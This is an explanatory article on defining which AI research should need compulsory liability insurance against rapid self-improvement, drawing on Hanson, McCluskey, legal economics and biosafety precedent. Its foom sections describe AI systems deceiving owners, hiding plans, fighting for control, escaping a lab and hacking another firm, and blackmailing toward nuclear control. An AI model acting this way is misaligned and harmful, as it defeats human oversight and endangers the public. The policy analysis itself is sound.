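# Defining which AI research must be insured against rapid self-improvement

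## The proposal to insure risky AI research

Compulsory insurance for AI research is a proposed rule that would require developers to buy liability insurance, or prove that they could pay for any accidents themselves, before working on certain kinds of artificial intelligence. Its supporters are mainly concerned that an AI system could improve itself so fast that its developers lose control of it, a scenario informally called "foom". The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Foom Liability* proposed heavy damages for harms that resemble the early stages of foom, with insurance to make sure that developers could pay them. Peter McCluskey's reply with the same title (2023) asked which companies would have to buy insurance and how much coverage they should have.

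Any such rule needs a coverage test that states which projects, models or companies must carry insurance. A test can be too broad and include safe projects, or too narrow and miss dangerous ones. McCluskey thought the difficulty of writing the test was the most likely reason for the scheme to disappoint.

### Liability and insurance

A person who suffers harm can sue whoever caused it, and a court can order the defendant to pay damages. Under the negligence rule, the defendant pays only if they failed to take proper care, so a driver who hits a cyclist despite driving carefully owes nothing. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not anyone was careless. For example, according to *Strict Liability*, a law-school handout, the owner of a wild animal is liable for any physical harm it does. An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated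 and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A court applying this rule needs to know the species and can ignore the temperament of the individual animal. Much of the difficulty in insuring AI research arises because software has no species that a court could use in this way.

Both rules lose force against a defendant who cannot pay. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000, because a court can collect no more than that. Write x for the cost of taking care, p(x) for the chance of an accident (which falls as care rises), h for the harm and y for the assets of the person who might cause it. The level of care that is best for everyone taken together minimises

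x + p(x) · h

but the person choosing it minimises

x + p(x) · min(y, h).

When y is smaller than h, the accident has too little weight in the second sum, so the person takes too little care. Someone with very small assets takes none. A person whose assets are smaller than the harm may also take up an activity that should not happen at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The problem is worse under strict liability, which Hanson's proposal uses, than under negligence, because a careful defendant pays nothing under the negligence rule and so has a stronger reason to be careful.

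People in this position have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who bought the full $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Legislatures therefore require insurance for some activities, such as driving and transporting hazardous waste. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance this person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person has to weigh half of the expected harm before deciding whether to go ahead.

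Requiring insurance can stop worthwhile activities, because some people would gain more than $10,000 from the activity but do not have the cash for the full premium. The effect on care also depends on whether the insurer can observe it. With $500,000 of cover, a person who lowers the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premium if the insurer notices the improvement. Without insurance, the same effort would have been worth $100. If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium does not change, and the insured person has less reason to be careful than without insurance.

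### Models, agents and self-improvement

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Developers then refine the model, partly through fine-tuning, further training that changes its behaviour or skills at low cost. They can also use distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

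Using a model after training is called inference, and the computation each use takes is called inference compute. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more inference compute but lets them solve harder problems. A finished product usually combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

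Lawmakers tend to reserve the heaviest duties for frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Most US laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, uses the same figure in a template bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so anyone can run or change it. An agent is a model with tools and software that let it take many steps toward a goal without being directed at each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives examples of what agents do, such as creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents.

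Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the process as a chain in which one system creates a second, the second a third, and so on. Ord applies the term whether humans still do almost all of the research or AI does all of it, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. Partial examples already exist, since developers use AI to find better training algorithms, write code for new AI systems and run experiments that improve them.

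Ord gives several reasons why rapid self-improvement could be extremely dangerous. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. A single system with bad aims could corrupt all of its successors. Larger jumps in capability between models would leave no chance to learn from the damage done by moderately powerful systems, and a company only months ahead of a rival might pull far ahead. The difficulty for insurers is that ordinary progress and rapid self-improvement can begin with the same activity.

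### Hanson's damages formula

Hanson is less worried than many about sudden catastrophe from AI, and he did not want policy to hang on his own estimate of the risk or on anyone else's. He looked for a rule that would do much good if the danger of foom is high and cost little if it is low. He begins by spelling out what the scenario requires:

1. The owners of an AI system give it the task of improving itself.
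2. The system finds an unusually large innovation for that task. The innovation stays secret, helps with a very wide range of tasks and goes on producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude of ability.
3. The system somehow becomes an agent, with a wide scope of values and actions.
4. Its values, meaning whatever best explains its choices, change radically as it grows.
5. The owners notice nothing worrying, or fail to act on it, until the system can hide its plans or wrest control of itself from them and resist opposition.
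6. The system keeps growing, then acts on its changed values and kills everyone.

Hanson reasons that such a specific chain of events should have many near misses for every complete case. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, try to take control and fail, or take control but have abilities too narrow to threaten humanity. If the law made owners pay for these lesser events, and pay more the closer each came to the full scenario, owners would work to prevent them. Much of that work would also guard against the worst case.

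The proposal has to rely on near misses because nobody could collect damages for the worst case. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), and he includes disasters well short of extinction that no plausible insurance policy could cover.

The argument works only if small failures and large ones share causes, as some plainly do. One reader of the post gave the example of a company that lets an AI system send emails without limits or monitoring, which could contribute to a phishing fraud or, in principle, an engineered pandemic. But people who take foom most seriously often expect few near misses, because they think a system capable of seizing control would also know to wait until success was nearly certain. In that case the rule would seldom apply before it was too late. Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky,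 one of the best-known proponents of the foom scenario, responded that he could see the regime "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

Hanson builds his proposal from existing legal rules. Courts judge car accidents by negligence because they know what careful driving looks like. They apply strict liability to dynamite and pet tigers, where proper care is harder to judge, and Hanson would treat foom, or rapid self-improvement, the same way. He adds punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's loss, because some harms will never lead to a penalty. If only one case in ten does, damages of ten times the loss make the expected payment equal to the loss. Because the harm may exceed the owner's wealth, he would also require liability insurance.

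A commenter on the post disputed the comparison with dynamite, arguing that courts impose strict liability on activities they consider inherently dangerous, and that unfamiliarity is not enough. This is a good objection, because anyone who classes self-improving software with explosives has already accepted a fairly high estimate of its risk, which is the judgment Hanson hoped to avoid.

The damages follow from a formula:

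D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount the owner owes and H is the harm the victims suffered. M and F are numbers for lawmakers to choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was agentic
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
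- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

Hanson proposes no values for M and F. If M were $1 million, F were 3, and the victims lost $2 million, the sum in brackets would be $3 million, and each further condition would triple the amount owed.

| Conditions present (N) | Multiplier (3^N) | Damages owed (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $9 million |
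| 2 | 9 | $27 million |
| 4 | 81 | $243 million |
| 6 | 729 | about $2.2 billion |
| 8 | 6,561 | about $19.7 billion |

Lowering F from 3 to 2 greatly reduces the total, to $768 million in the eight-condition case. M matters most when the harm is slight. If a system met all eight conditions but did only $10,000 of damage before someone stopped it, the owner would owe about $66 million without M and about $6.6 billion with it. In June 2024 Hanson added that victims should receive only part of the total, with the rest going to "a much more diffuse recipient", presumably so that nobody could gain billions from a small injury.

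An exponential rule also gives litigants much to dispute. A single condition changes the award threefold, and the award also depends on how the court divides up events, a weakness that another commenter noticed. If a single incident causes $2 million of harm and meets four conditions, the owner owes $243 million. If the owner persuades the court to treat it as two incidents, each with $1 million of harm and two of the conditions, the total falls to $36 million.

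Most of the eight conditions correspond to steps in the scenario, but none covers the secret and enormous innovation on which the rest of the scenario depends. A court would have trouble establishing that an innovation was "lumpy", whereas it could hear evidence about whether a system lied to its operators or took someone's money.

### When nobody has been hurt

Several readers objected that liability applies to harm, not risk. If engineers catch a system trying to copy itself out of a laboratory and shut it down, that is a very near miss, but no one has lost anything, so no one can sue. When asked, Hanson defined a near miss more narrowly than the term suggests, as a case in which one party hurts another whom it had a duty not to hurt, an AI mediates the hurt, and at least one of the eight conditions is present. On this reading, the proposal increases the damages for harms over which victims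 could in principle already sue, rather than creating a new kind of lawsuit.

The answer settles the legal point but leaves a practical problem, because the owner pays nothing for an escape attempt that stays inside the laboratory. Readers also worried that a company that discovered its system preparing to break out would have a strong financial reason to keep this secret. The reply in the same discussion was that a company cannot tell in advance which near misses will come to light, so it must try to prevent them all to avoid penalties. This gives companies a reason to prevent accidents but does little to encourage them to report one that has already happened.

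Some near misses have victims. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The hacked company could at least try to show a loss, and a court using Hanson's formula could then ask which of the eight conditions had contributed.

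### Sorting before the harm instead of after it

A court applies Hanson's formula after an accident. By then, the victims have proved their losses, which determines H, and lawyers have used logs and testimony to establish which conditions held, which determines N. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether a project is dangerous, and no damages are owed if it hurts no one, however alarming it looked.

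For an insurance policy to be in force when an accident happens, someone must decide in advance who has to buy it, when H is unknown and most of the conditions counted in N have not occurred. Three of the eight conditions (self-improvement, agency and a wide scope of tasks) describe what a system is or what its owners use it for, and an inspector could look for them before release. An audit might reveal negligent monitoring. Deception, altered values, a struggle for control and theft happen later, if at all, so a coverage test cannot rest on them. Hanson would require insurance of "people at substantial risk of liability", which is sensible enough as a principle but leaves open how anyone would recognise those people.

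Mistakes by a court and mistakes in a coverage test also affect different parties. A court that wrongly counts a condition overcharges one defendant who has in fact caused harm. A coverage test that is too broad makes a whole class of developers pay premiums, though most of them will never hurt anybody. If the test is too narrow, the victims of an uninsured company have nothing to collect.

Lawyers and economists have long compared controlling risk through lawsuits with controlling it through advance rules. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay in full, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The possibility of a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts is a strong reason not to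 rely on lawsuits alone. But lawsuits have an advantage where developers know more about the risk than the authorities do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers know little about how developers build and test most advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Compulsory insurance is a compromise in which private insurers set the price of the risk, but the state still has to decide who must buy insurance.

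### McCluskey's version

McCluskey at first thought foom liability was nearly a total ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. On reflection, he favoured it as a modest improvement over any pause or ban that governments were likely to impose. He wanted the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide to be insured against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. The eight-condition award in the table above would fall within that range.

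His main argument was that whoever must pay for an accident, whether laboratory or insurer, has better reason to study the risk carefully than politicians, bureaucrats or industry committees do. He also saw less danger that established companies would use liability to shut out competitors, or that it would permanently stifle good technology.

He guessed that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company could pay for the worst outcomes. That might still influence the kind of developer who worried him most, a laboratory that was overconfident about safety but rational about money. Such a laboratory might dismiss talk of extinction but respond to an insurer who saw a 5% chance that its next system would start a minor war.

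McCluskey was unsure how large the policy should be. He imagined an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals and is then shut down "without any clear harm to innocent people". A penalty of around $10 billion seemed right to him, give or take a factor of ten. Under Hanson's narrower definition, an owner whose system hurt nobody would owe nothing, so McCluskey's version would need a fine, or some new kind of claim, in addition to ordinary damages. He thought penalties much above $10 billion would leave AGI research to the wealthiest organisations, and he was unsure whether those would be more responsible than small ones.

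He then set out how the requirement might turn out, assuming an international agreement to impose strict liability for foom-like accidents.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to write policies, expected court awards keep rising, and enforcement is airtight |
| Leaky ban | 55% | The rule slows large projects, while some dangerous work falls outside its definition |
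| Goldilocks | 10% | AGI arrives a year or two later, safety research grows, and the price of a policy falls from over $10 billion to $3 billion |
| Oligopoly | 10% | A handful of companies buy cover for perhaps $10 billion each, small ones drop out, and insurers add little to safety |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies press on regardless of the cost, or insure themselves |

McCluskey gave no separate probability for a sixth scenario, rivalry between China and the West, because he treated it as part of the leaky ban. He feared that China would see the restrictions partly as an attempt to keep it out of the AI revolution. He also expected some countries to tolerate fly-by-night insurers whose policies would cover little of the damage.

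Small aircraft offer a rough precedent for the permanent ban. McCluskey believes liability rules stifled innovation there, and he quotes a complaint that most private planes are now either forty years old or homemade. He gives a permanent ban only a 5% chance because it would require far better suppression of unauthorised research than he knew how to arrange. A leaky ban would not require such suppression. It would arise if lawmakers tried in good faith to restrict dangerous software and leave useful software alone, but could not find wording that separates the two.

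McCluskey compares the problem to Uber and Airbnb. Many cities had rules against unlicensed taxis and hotels, and the two companies competed with taxis and hotels without meeting the formal definition of either. He expects that "clever startups" would respond to an insurance requirement in the same way and build unlicensed AGI just outside its terms. The comparison is imperfect because a gap in a taxi rule costs taxi companies money, whereas a gap in an AI rule could endanger people outside the industry. But AI developers could still use the definition to work out what to avoid, and those facing the highest premiums would have the most to gain from avoiding it.

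In this scenario, the established laboratories postpone their riskiest large training runs, which also delays safety research that depends on more powerful models. McCluskey thought safety researchers might gain one to five years, but the delay would also increase the chance that a more reckless developer builds AGI. He could not say whether the world would end up safer.

Copies of existing models are another way for risky work to escape the insurance requirement. McCluskey doubted that open-source clones of the leading language models would be smarter than the originals, because he expected expensive training to remain important. But he feared the clones might be more dangerous, because they attract reckless tinkerers who turn them into agents. A rule that covers only the original developer would miss these tinkerers, while one that covers everyone who alters a published model would include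 many harmless people.

McCluskey's probabilities are guesses from 2023, which he called "vague intuitions" and did not derive from data or a model. They are all conditional on an international agreement that states have not yet reached. His reason for ranking the leaky ban first deserves more weight than his 55% estimate, because it rests on how people respond to legal definitions rather than on the state of AI in a particular year. He gave foom insurance a 5% chance of bringing an important safety benefit, which he still considered significant given the stakes.

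In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and require AI companies to hold extensive liability insurance before releasing models (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

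## Why safe and dangerous software are hard to tell apart

A coverage test can be over-inclusive, which makes safe projects pay for insurance, or under-inclusive, which leaves dangerous ones uninsured. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that definitions of frontier models can also be under-inclusive, leaving out risky systems that lawmakers meant to regulate.

Over-inclusion is hard to avoid when dangerous projects are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 AI projects are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones will flag 9 dangerous projects and about 100 safe ones. The table shows how these results change with the test's accuracy.

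| Dangerous projects caught | Safe projects wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | about 509 | 2% |
| 90% | 1% | about 109 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | about 110 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | about 19 | 47% |

Catching almost every dangerous project hardly changes the last column, while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to nearly half.

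Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on how the benefit of insuring a dangerous project compares with the cost of insuring a safe one. The test with a 1% false-alarm rate covers 9 dangerous projects and 100 safe ones, so it is worth using if the benefit is more than about 11 times the cost. Making all 10,000 projects buy insurance would add one dangerous project and about 9,890 safe ones, which is worthwhile only if the benefit is at least 9,890 times the cost. If insuring a safe project wastes $1 million, insuring a dangerous one must bring a benefit of about $11 million to justify the test and almost $10 billion to justify extending insurance to every project. People who agree on a test's accuracy can still disagree about whether to use it if they expect different amounts of harm. Hanson hoped to keep such estimates out of the policy, but lawmakers need them to decide how broad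 the coverage test should be.

An insurer faces the same problem as a lawmaker in telling which of the 109 flagged projects are dangerous. If it could tell, it would charge the safe ones very little, and a false alarm would cost much less than it would under a ban. Suppose each dangerous project has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. An insurer that cannot identify the 9 dangerous projects must spread their combined expected loss of $900 million over all 109, or about $8.3 million each. Safe projects then pay millions for a risk they do not create, and dangerous ones pay about a twelfth of their expected loss.

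### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can inspect every other program and always sort them correctly by what they do. Rice's theorem applies to any non-trivial property of a program's behavior, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Behavior here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not how its author wrote it.

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Rice's theorem follows in a few steps:

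1. Suppose that an inspector could always tell whether a program will ever output working code for a cyberattack.
2. Take a program A that does output such code, and any other program B.
3. Write a third program, C, which first runs B on some chosen input, discards the result, and then runs A.
4. If B stops, C goes on to output the attack code. If B runs forever, C never reaches A and outputs nothing.
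5. The inspector's verdict on C therefore reveals whether B stops. Turing proved that no procedure can always do this, so the inspector cannot exist.

The same construction works for other non-trivial properties, with a small change for those that a program has when it outputs nothing.

The theorem leaves a regulator several options. One is to use a cautious inspector that passes only the programs it can show to be safe. It will never pass a dangerous program but will reject some harmless ones. Many compilers, which turn a programmer's text into something a computer can run, already work this way and refuse some programs that would have run correctly.

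A regulator can also ask the developer for a proof of safety, since a computer can check a proof even when finding one is very hard. Any developer without a proof would have to buy insurance. This could work for a narrow guarantee, such as one that a program never alters files outside one folder. It is much less promising for an agent that browses the web and negotiates with people, because someone would first have to define safe behaviour mathematically.

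Finally, the theorem assumes that programs have unlimited memory and time, but a regulator may consider only systems with fixed limits. With fixed memory, a program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so an inspector could in principle follow it until it does. In practice, even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A neural network performs a fixed number of operations to produce each output, so it will certainly stop, but nobody could try every possible input.

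Rice's theorem is therefore a weak argument against compulsory insurance. It rules out a perfect automatic inspector, and a regulator can manage with an imperfect one.

### Danger depends on more than the code

A more serious obstacle is that even someone who fully understood the code could not always tell whether a project was dangerous. For example, a short program might make small changes to another program and keep any that raise its score. This is a homework exercise if it runs on a student's laptop and the score comes from a puzzle. Almost the same code could come close to what Hanson wanted to insure if it ran on 100,000 specialised chips, used a score for skill at AI research, and had permission to replace its own model. The same training program can also produce a translator or a writer of malicious software, depending on the examples it is given. And a model that can only answer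 questions poses different risks from the same model with a company's passwords and a user who wants to commit fraud.

An inspector could examine the hardware, data, tools and users as well as the code. This would help, but other people choose many of these things after the inspection and can change them. The developer of a model may not know which customer will connect it to a bank account. Lawmakers also have to decide where one company's responsibility ends and another's begins. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the practical difficulties this causes when "model" has no clear definition of its own.

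A system's code and parameters still limit what it can do. An ordinary spam filter can't become an AI researcher, whoever uses it and whatever hardware it runs on. Inspection can therefore rule out danger in many weak systems, but not in capable ones, whose danger depends on how people use them. Motor insurers face a similar problem, so they ask about the driver and the mileage as well as the car. A coverage test could likewise apply to a model in a stated setting, but someone would have to repeat it whenever the setting changed.

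### Rules, standards and fixed lines

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which are precise, and standards, which leave more to judgement. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, whereas courts work out what a standard required afterwards. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone needs legal advice or a court decides a case.

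Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form. If a rule costs K more to write than a standard and saves k in every case, it becomes cheaper once there are more than K/k cases. With K at $5 million and k at $50,000, that happens after 100 cases. A rule would be far cheaper for 10,000 similar software projects, but a standard may be cheaper for a handful of leading laboratories, especially if the technology changes so fast that lawmakers must rewrite the rule every year. Kaplow also pointed out that rules can be complex. People often compare a simple rule with a complex standard and blame the rule's errors on its precision, when a more detailed rule might have avoided them.

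Compulsory insurance is another reason to prefer rules to standards, because a developer must buy the policy before any accident happens. A standard could work only if an official told each developer in advance whether it had to buy insurance.

A fixed line is weak because firms can see exactly where it is. Many French labour regulations begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many firms stay just below that size. AI developers would have a similar incentive. If insurance costs $8 million and becomes compulsory above a certain amount of training compute, a developer whose plans exceed the line by 5% can save the whole premium by training slightly less, which hardly changes the risk. Developers with projects far above the line would lose more by shrinking them, so they are more likely to pay,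 unless they can get the same abilities another way.

A vague standard makes this kind of adjustment harder, but it also leads some companies to take costly precautions that the law does not require and others to break the law without meaning to.

### What a definition can contain

US and European lawmakers have tried to define the most advanced AI models. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, compares these attempts in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* and identifies five elements a definition can contain.

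| Element | Example | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs | Training compute, number of parameters, size of the dataset | Easy to measure, and developers can estimate them before training | They indicate danger only indirectly and become outdated as training methods improve |
| Capabilities | Scores on standard tests, or a described skill | They remain relevant when training becomes more efficient | They are hard to measure, and usually impossible to measure before training ends |
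| Risk | A serious threat to public safety | It can leave out powerful models that are demonstrably safe | It is even harder to measure than capability |
| Epistemic elements | Whether regulators already understand models of this kind | They single out unfamiliar dangers, and models leave the category as they become familiar | They require a substitute measure or an official's judgement |
| Deployment context | Number of users, or use by the military or the public | It gives some idea of the kind and scale of possible harm | It is rarely enough by itself |

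President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used both a standard and a rule. Its main definition applied to models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". A temporary definition, meant to last until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed one, set a threshold for training compute, which was 10^26 operations for general-purpose models. A company could use arithmetic to check whether its model met the temporary definition, but two experts might disagree about whether it met the main one.

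A compute threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. The Institute's analysis connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. Advances in technology can also make a measure obsolete even if no one tries to evade it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their theoretical number of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to meet that definition, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped making sense, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

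The epistemic element may suit insurance particularly well, because insurers find it hardest to price risks that have no history. US law already singles out unfamiliar chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals already made in the country, and any chemical not on it is "new" and needs a licence. A similar AI rule could require more insurance for unfamiliar kinds of model and less once experience had accumulated. Another post from the Institute for Law & AI draws a parallel with generic drugs, which get a less rigorous review if their makers can show they are similar enough to an approved drug. But unlike a listed chemical, which stays the same, a familiar model can become dangerous when someone gives it new tools.

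Someone also has to keep the definition up to date. Agencies can usually change regulations faster than Congress can change statutes, but US courts now decide for themselves what an unclear law means, instead of having to accept an agency's reasonable reading. Under the old rule, manufacturers lost a challenge to the Department of Energy's 2010 decision that "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. They argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, but the court deferred to the department. Congress could reduce the risk of a court rejecting an agency's definition by explicitly giving the agency the power to define which AI projects need insurance.

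Lawmakers do not need to borrow an existing definition of frontier AI to decide which research must be insured. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo (2025), commenting on a draft report by a California working group, agreed with the group that different AI policies need different criteria for inclusion. A definition used for reporting duties can be broad because a report costs little, but an insurance requirement that costs millions of dollars needs a more accurate one.

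### The precedent of gain-of-function research

Biologists and US officials have spent years on a similar problem. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or infect new hosts, often to help scientists predict outbreaks or design vaccines. A small part of this work could start a pandemic. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University points out that the term "gain-of-function" also covers much research that is not high risk, so it does little to identify the dangerous part.

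In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. The *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) described the kind of review that agencies needed before they could end the pause. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, were likely to cause serious illness or death on a large scale, and resulted from work that increased their ability to spread or cause disease. The guidance excluded natural strains, surveillance, and work on vaccine production, and it did not bind the agencies.

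Because a pathogen had to meet both conditions, the definition could miss one that spread extremely well but killed a small share of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that a federal advisory board wanted to widen the definition, and noted that Covid did enormous damage despite a low fatality rate.

Another difficulty is deciding what to compare a modified version with. In an experiment at Boston University that year, researchers combined an early strain of the Covid virus with the spike protein of the much milder Omicron variant and tested the result on mice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) rebuked the university for not asking permission. According to *COVID research transparency* (2022), an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, the altered virus was less lethal than the original. But it killed more mice than Omicron did,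 so whether the researchers had "enhanced" a virus depended on which parent was used for comparison. A test for self-improving software would have the same problem, since a modified model may be stronger than one predecessor and weaker than another.

The next version was longer and more exact. Its authors dropped the term "gain of function" because it was vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) created two categories. Research belonged to Category 1 if it met three conditions:

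- it used an agent from a defined set of dangerous pathogens and toxins
- scientists could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment
- someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification

Category 2 covered work that could create or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and it required stricter review. To qualify, a pathogen now needed to cause only "moderate to severe disease", which made it easier to include a virus like Covid. Under the policy, an experiment counted only if relevant experts saw a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, which excluded experiments where the outcome was possible but highly unlikely.

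*Science* reported in *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) that the policy covered more experiments than before but was narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance. The biosafety specialist Gigi Gronvall, who worried more about impeding useful research, thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Approval from both sides suggests that combining a list, specified outcomes and a judgement of risk was a reasonable compromise. The policy's main gap was dangerous work with agents outside the list, where the government mostly asked scientists to be vigilant.

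The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and the ability to infect new hosts. The work also had to be able to cause "significant societal consequences". The order did not list pathogens or specify how likely the consequences had to be. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the wording was vague and so broad that it could stop low-risk studies with large benefits. In *DGOF Research elements of EO 14292* (2025), the research consortium EBRC urged the government to adopt a precise and narrow definition.

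Funding agencies had to act on the order before anyone had clarified it. They suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and the 2024 policy had specifically left it off the Category 1 list. The suspensions also stopped some antibody research not directly connected to a pathogen. These look like clear cases of over-inclusion, though the studies might have raised other concerns that the article does not mention.

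The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It keeps the seven outcomes and bans federal funding for research that seeks them, achieves them or has a substantial risk of achieving them. It describes the change as a move from lists to a "risk-based approach". Almost any microbe that can harm a living thing now counts as a biological agent, so whether the policy covers a project depends largely on whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as an event with "a substantially negative outcome" or similar effects on public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. As part of this definition, reviewers should also weigh the benefits of medical research against the harm.

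Scientists must apply this definition to their own work before they apply for funding. If a project might qualify, an independent board must confirm that it does not before an agency can fund it. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report banned research can lose its federal funding for up to five years. A cautious scientist therefore has good reason to drop a harmless project that might look suspicious, while one who is relaxed about the risks could conclude that the ban covers very little. Lipsitch made a similar point, telling *Science* that the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

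Each version of the definition had a different weakness. The 2017 definition could miss contagious but less deadly viruses, the 2024 list could miss unfamiliar agents, and the current wording can reach any agent but leaves scientists much less certain whether their work is covered. AI regulators start from a worse position, because biologists at least have named pathogens with known records of spread and disease. AI regulators would also have to decide how to treat work that is harmless until someone takes a further step. The 2026 policy generally allows scientists to design a dangerous organism on a computer but applies once they propose to make it. That line is harder to draw for software, because the design and the finished product can be the same file.

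The biological rules also work mainly through federal grants. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that the ban does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money must report any such work that might qualify. It also reported that officials are considering wider controls. Private companies build most advanced AI, so an insurance requirement would have to apply to them directly, whether or not they receive federal grants.

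## Drawing the line by training compute

Lawmakers who regulate private AI developers directly have mostly used training compute to decide which ones to cover. The European Union and three US states now have such laws, which mainly require safety plans, evaluations, incident reports and audits. A legislature could also require insurance above the same compute threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

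A test for insurance coverage has to work before an accident, and preferably before the model exists. Training compute is one of the few measures that can be applied that early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes its advantages. Developers plan their chips and data carefully because both are expensive, so they can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. Outsiders can check a count of chips and hours without learning how the model works. Large runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold falls mainly on the organisations with the most money.

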